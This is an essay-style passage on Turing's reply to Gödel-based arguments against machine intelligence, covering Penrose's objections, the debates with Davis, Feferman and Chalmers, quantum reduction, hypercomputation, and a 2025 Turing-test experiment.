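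The multi-machine picture also has a logical difficulty, which Turing knew about: a program that alters its own instructions by fixed rules is still a single program. In 1948 he called talk of a machine changing its own instructions "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. In 1950 he agreed that the rules that completely describe a learning machine never change. So if some computable rule leads from each stage of the mind to the next, a single machine can generate the whole series, and the six-step proof applies to that machine.

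Copeland quotes Gödel making much the same point to the philosopher Hao Wang about a series of improving machines: if the general plan is mechanical, "the whole race can be summarised in one machine". Copeland leaves open whether the plan is computable, but says it cannot be if people are able in principle to settle every mathematical question. He suggests that Turing might have traced the uncomputability to randomness. But as Hodges points out, Turing was content to use the digits of π as a random sequence, and a Turing machine can compute those. Changing one's methods at random also does nothing to ensure that the new methods are correct.

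Learning therefore cannot replace fallibility in Turing's answer. If a mind develops by a computable rule, the machine that generates all its stages must sometimes give a wrong answer or none, and Turing needs the reply he gave in 1947. If the rule is uncomputable, the mind as a whole is not a Turing machine, which is what the objector claimed. Adding a teacher does not remove the problem, because the same question applies to the machine and the teacher together. Turing's explicit wording in 1947 and 1948 supports Hodges's reading. Copeland and Piccinini add an account of how a fallible machine could become good at mathematics.

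### The radio talks and the 1954 article

Hodges thinks that Turing became less confident after 1950. In his Hamburg talk, Hodges said that Turing raised the question of Gödel's theorem "with less assertiveness" in his 1951 broadcast than in his paper of the year before. Hodges's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also says that Turing dealt with the argument "rather less certainly".

Hodges seems to have treated two of Turing's radio talks as one. He quotes a remark on quantum mechanics from "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, but Turing does not mention Gödel in that talk. The remarks on Gödel come from "A Heretical Theory", which Turing gave on a BBC discussion programme at about the same time.

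In that talk Turing did not dispute that a mathematician could find an answer where a machine fails, and he wondered whether anyone could ever prove his view of machines. His tone was more modest than in 1950, but he still held that machines could simulate the human mind "very closely", and he ended by predicting that they would eventually take control.

The other evidence is "Solvable and Unsolvable Problems", a popular article from 1954 and the last Turing published. In it, he proved that no systematic method can determine, for every puzzle, whether it has a solution. From this he derived a version of Gödel's result, that no systematic method of proof can settle every mathematical question. He ended by writing that such results go some way towards showing, within mathematics itself, "the inadequacy of 'reason' unsupported by common sense".

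Hodges finds this ending rather lame, and remarks that nobody yet knew how to put common sense into a computer. He suspects that Turing always had some doubt about whether his answer to Gödel's theorem worked. In his essay on the Turing test, he also observes that Turing did not claim this time that a machine could also have common sense. He thinks Turing's dogmatism about machine intelligence probably peaked in 1950.

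The article is about puzzles and methods of proof, though, so Turing had little reason to discuss whether machines could be intelligent. Copeland takes "reason" here to mean purely algorithmic methods, and connects common sense with the "intuition" of the 1938 thesis. Turing had also said in his 1947 lecture that people doing a calculation can use common sense to judge how accurate their answers are, but "with a digital computer we can no longer rely on common sense". A few minutes later he asked the same audience for fair play for machines. He evidently did not think that existing computers' lack of common sense counted against machine intelligence, so his silence about machine intelligence in 1954 is weak evidence that he had come to doubt it.

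## Penrose's reply on error, and the physics of the brain

Penrose knew Turing's answer and rejected it. *Shadows of the Mind* quotes Turing on the subject, and Penrose later said the quotation was apparently Turing's "let-out" from the Gödel argument. He replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, so the argument should concern what they can establish beyond doubt. If he is right, something in the brain goes beyond computation. Penrose looks for it in a part of quantum physics that Turing was also studying when he died.

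### Errors that mathematicians can correct

The standard of proof in *The Emperor's New Mind* already suggests a reply to the objection that human error defeats Penrose's Gödel argument. By that standard, a faulty proof contains a step that does not reduce to anything simple and obvious, and another mathematician can find that step. Penrose developed the point in *Shadows of the Mind* and defended it against critics who raised the objection in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*.

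McDermott had mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof stood for eleven years before anyone noticed an error in it. Penrose answers that the error was correctable, and that Kempe's work supplied an important ingredient of the correct proof of 1976. He says that mathematicians are concerned with ideas much more than with the symbols on the page, and that, given enough time and perseverance, they can normally tell whether an argument meets an impersonal standard of correctness.

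Penrose then concedes that it may seem "not unreasonable" that mathematicians are entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. But he asks how computational beings could recognise such an ideal and come closer to it. Turing's position supplies an answer, because a computable method can approximate an uncomputable standard. A program can settle more and more cases of the halting problem as its programmers give it more time and stronger axioms, although no program settles them all.

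Penrose also warns that if mathematical reasoning were "fundamentally unsound", the whole of science would collapse with it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks mathematics is full of falsehoods, but Turing needed only the much weaker claim that the human procedure for producing theorems could go wrong. It could do so on some question nobody has yet asked, even if every theorem in the textbooks is true.

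The most intricate part of Penrose's defence concerns imaginary robots that do mathematics by computation alone and sometimes make mistakes. He considers a finite set of statements of the form "this computation never halts" that the robots regard as established beyond doubt. If a computational safeguard could remove every error from this set, the remaining statements would give a sound formal system. The robots know the procedures used to construct them, so Penrose thinks they could work out what this system is and trust it. They would then accept its Gödel sentence, which the system cannot prove. He concludes that errors can save the computational view only if a "conspiracy" prevents every such safeguard from working.

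The argument can fail without any conspiracy. Because the set is finite, some program removes exactly the false statements, if only by containing a list of them. But the robots may be unable to know beyond doubt which program that is. Without this knowledge they cannot conclude that the remaining system is sound, and the argument fails for the same reason as the simpler version, which needed mathematicians to know that their own algorithm was sound.

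### What Davis, Feferman and Chalmers deny

The American logician Martin Davis took Turing's side in *The Universal Computer* (2000). According to Hodges's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Davis endorses the view that mathematicians make mistakes, as machines do, and attacks Penrose for arguing that human error is not significant. Davis therefore rejects the premise that mathematicians' reasoning is sound. Hodges traces Penrose's position to Platonism, the view that mathematical truths exist independently of anyone's thinking.

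In the notes to his Hamburg talk, Hodges praises Davis's book but regrets that it makes Penrose seem unaware of the argument from mistakes, when Penrose "devotes considerable space to arguing against this position". The complaint is fair, since several sections of *Shadows* deal with error. But Hodges does not say that Penrose's arguments succeed. In his encyclopedia entry, he calls Turing's argument "still very much alive" and does not settle the dispute.

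Feferman agrees with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he objects to how Penrose gets from a formal system to the truth of its Gödel sentence. As Feferman reconstructs it, Penrose holds that we trust a system because we understand what it is about and see that its axioms are true. For set theory, this means believing in a definite totality of infinite sets, which Feferman considers highly problematic. He points out that logicians can instead support a system's consistency by proving that it is consistent if some more trustworthy system is. Nearly all the mathematics that science uses, he says, needs no stronger assumptions than Peano arithmetic.

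Penrose replies that his argument needs very little Platonism. It concerns only statements that a particular computation never halts, which he calls P-sentences, and even a weak Platonist accepts that each of these is either true or false. This answers the worry about infinite sets, but not Feferman's other point, that people can have good grounds for accepting a Gödel sentence without any special insight into mathematical reality. Those grounds still depend on trusting some system, however, so Feferman has made the required trust easier to justify without removing the need for it.

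Chalmers refuses to rely on human error to answer Penrose. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, he says that if our unsoundness were the only problem for Penrose's argument, then no sound system could match some parts of our arithmetical ability, and we would need our mistakes to see that Gödel sentences are true. He finds this implausible, and grants Penrose that people are fundamentally sound even if they sometimes make mistakes in practice.

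He relies instead on the brain's complexity to answer Penrose's simpler argument. A simulation of a whole brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules that we could check one by one. We might discover which system we are by studying the brain. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because we would be using observations that did not come from the system itself.

He objects to Penrose's newer argument on the grounds that we cannot know beyond doubt that we are sound, and he supports this with a short proof. The proof uses an idea from Daryl McCullough, another commentator on *Shadows*, and applies even to a reasoner that is not a computer. Let G be a statement equivalent to "this reasoner does not believe G".

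1. If the reasoner believed G, it would also believe that it did not believe G. But it is aware of its own beliefs, so its beliefs would contradict each other.
2. The reasoner can follow step 1. If it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G.
3. That is exactly what G says, so the reasoner now believes G, and by step 1 its beliefs are inconsistent.

Penrose answers that the beliefs must concern only halting. To defend this, he imagines a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. It can privately trust its own assertions without contradiction, because G is not a P-sentence and so the reasoner never has to say whether G is true. This reasoner is not a computer, since it solves the halting problem.

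The restriction does not prevent the contradiction if the reasoner is a computer program. In that case, "this program never asserts G" means that a certain search never ends, so it is a P-sentence and the contradiction returns. Penrose can welcome this result, because it means that no program can trust itself in the way his imaginary reasoner does. But he still has to show that human beings can. Chalmers thinks that we may be sound without being able to know it unassailably, and Penrose's example does not rule this out.

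### Turing's thesis about physical action

In *Shadows*, Penrose writes that Turing probably regarded all physical action, including that of a human brain, as reducible to the action of some Turing machine. Penrose calls this "Turing's thesis". It is a much broader claim than the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns mechanical methods of calculation.

Hodges says in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this thesis goes beyond Turing's explicit words but fairly describes what the 1950 paper assumes. He gives two reasons in *Alan Turing: the logical and physical basis of computing* (2007). Turing estimated the brain's storage capacity, which would have been pointless unless he had a simulation of the brain in mind. Turing also answered the objection that the nervous system is continuous while a digital computer moves in separate steps, a difference that would not matter if the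 brain's physical nature were irrelevant. In his Hamburg talk, Hodges calls the thesis the essential point on which Penrose disagrees with Turing.

Turing knew that tiny differences can have large effects. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre, he wrote, might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A computer cannot follow such a system exactly, but in his answer about continuity Turing suggested that it could imitate what the brain does if its designers added some random choices. As Hodges points out, Penrose agrees with Turing that this kind of chaos is of no use to the brain, so he needs a different physical process, one that no computer can imitate even approximately.

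### Reduction

In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states we would normally regard as alternatives, such as being in one place and in another. Between measurements, the state changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation, and physicists can calculate what it will become. A measurement gives only one of the alternatives. This change is called reduction, and standard theory predicts only the probability of each outcome. The mathematician John von Neumann clearly separated the two processes in 1932, but physicists still don't agree on when or how reduction occurs.

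In a summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) argues that physical law has room for action that no computer could simulate, but probably only where present physics has an important gap, such as reduction. He also has reasons unrelated to the mind for wanting a new theory, since he considers the two quantum processes inconsistent with each other.

Penrose's proposal relies on gravity. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, mass bends space and time, so an object in a superposition of two positions also puts space-time into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose thinks that such a state is unstable and settles into one of its alternatives without any observer. Physicists can calculate how long this takes in simple cases. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Once enough protein has moved, the superposition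 would settle into one arrangement, which could alter the connections between thousands of neurons at once. Penrose thinks the uncomputable element is mainly in which arrangement results, rather than in when the superposition settles.

Penrose admits that he can establish little of this. He says the theory he needs "has yet to be discovered", and he calls his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable "far from conclusive". He notes that in a very similar proposal by other physicists, the outcome of reduction is purely random. When the commentator Stanley Klein asked how a delicate quantum state could survive in microtubules and spread from one neuron to the next, Penrose agreed that this was a fundamental problem.

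The physics therefore suggests where an uncomputable law might operate but provides no independent evidence that such a law exists, so almost the whole case for uncomputability still comes from the Gödel argument. Chalmers adds in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that even a correct theory of this kind would not explain consciousness, because it is no clearer why quantum processes should produce experience than why computations should.

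### Turing's late work on quantum mechanics

Turing himself raised quantum mechanics in "Can Digital Computers Think?", his BBC talk of May 1951. He explained that a computer can imitate any other machine, and so perhaps the brain, but only if that machine's behaviour "is in principle predictable by calculation". He said that nobody knew how to do such a calculation for the brain, and that the astronomer Sir Arthur Eddington had even argued from the indeterminacy principle in quantum mechanics that no such prediction is possible in theory.

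In his Lausanne lecture, *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, Hodges calls this the only sentence in Turing's work that points towards something physical that might not be reducible to Turing machines. He credits Copeland with drawing attention to it, but rejects Copeland's suggestion that it is linked to oracles, which Turing did not mention. Hodges instead links the sentence to Turing's youth. Turing had learned quantum mechanics from Eddington's writing, and in an essay of about 1932 he suggested that the human will controls atoms in a small part of the brain.

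Hodges thinks the sentence marks a change from 1950, when Turing was content to imitate such effects with random choices. The sentence is weak evidence for that, because Turing reported Eddington's opinion without saying whether he shared it. Unpredictability is also a weaker obstacle to machine intelligence than uncomputability. If reduction is simply random, nobody can predict what a particular brain will do next, but a computer with a source of random numbers might still behave as intelligently as that brain.

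There is better evidence that Turing worked on reduction at the end of his life. In a letter to Robin Gandy, his friend and former student, he mentioned his attempt at a new quantum mechanics and admitted that it "won't really work". After Turing's death in June 1954, Gandy described this work in a letter to Newman, which Hodges quotes. Turing had joked that he could not cope with infinitely many dimensions and would have about a hundred instead. He had also found that, according to standard theory, continual observation prevents a quantum system from changing, which Gandy called the "Turing Paradox".

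Over a brief time t, the probability that a system has left its original state is about ct², where c is a constant. If someone measures the system N times in one second, each interval lasts 1/N seconds, so the chance of a change in any one interval is about c/N². Over all N intervals, the chance is about c/N, which approaches zero as N grows. Physicists now call this the quantum Zeno effect. Gandy and Turing put the argument to some theoretical physicists, who replied that continual observation is impossible.

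The rest is conjecture. Hodges suggests that Turing was "more probably" looking for a way to make quantum mechanics predictable, which would have closed the gap that Eddington's argument opened in Turing's case for machine intelligence. If so, Turing wanted the opposite of what Penrose wants. The suggestion fits Turing's postwar views, but Hodges quotes nothing in which Turing connects his late work on physics with the brain. In 2007 Hodges wrote that "we cannot tell", because Turing's ideas might have led in new directions.

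The two aims are also less opposed than they sound. Penrose, like Turing on Hodges's reading, expects reduction to follow a definite law rather than happen at random. They differ over whether a computer could calculate the outcome of that law.

### Penrose and hypercomputation

Some computer scientists have proposed machines that could compute what no Turing machine can, an idea they call hypercomputation. Hodges objects to listing Penrose among them. Penrose thinks the brain depends on an uncomputable law, but he does not propose building a device that answers uncomputable questions.

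Hodges thinks the proposed machines merely replace the infinite time a Turing machine would need with some other infinite resource. One design takes its first step in a second, the next in half a second, the next in a quarter, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. Its parts would have to be able to move at unlimited speed. Another design uses a physical quantity whose value is an uncomputable number. But there are computable numbers arbitrarily close to any uncomputable number, so no measurement of finite precision can tell them apart. The number is uncomputable only because of its endless tail of digits, which the slightest disturbance would wipe out.

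These are strong objections to the machines. Penrose avoids them partly because he has not said what his law is, so there is no mechanism to examine. A related difficulty, raised by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, does affect him. By Penrose's account, *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995) argues that a person produces only a finite amount of behaviour in a lifetime, which some computer program could reproduce exactly. If so, no observation of what people do could show that they are not computers.

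Penrose replies that the same reasoning would prevent us from learning any physical law, since astronomers also have only finitely many observations of the planets. We accept a theory because it explains the observations well, and if the best theory is uncomputable, we should believe that nature is uncomputable too. His answer is reasonable, but it depends on a theory that nobody has yet found.

### Whether a machine would be found out

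Penrose also writes that a computer that lacks genuine understanding will in most cases "eventually be found out, when subjected to sensitive enough questioning". Hodges concludes that, on Penrose's view, no computer will ever pass the full Turing test. Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years the average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

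Machines have now done much better than that. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange text messages for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. The experiment tested short conversations, while Penrose's prediction concerns questioning without a time limit. That makes his prediction hard to refute, because a machine that passes a test of any length might still fail a longer one.
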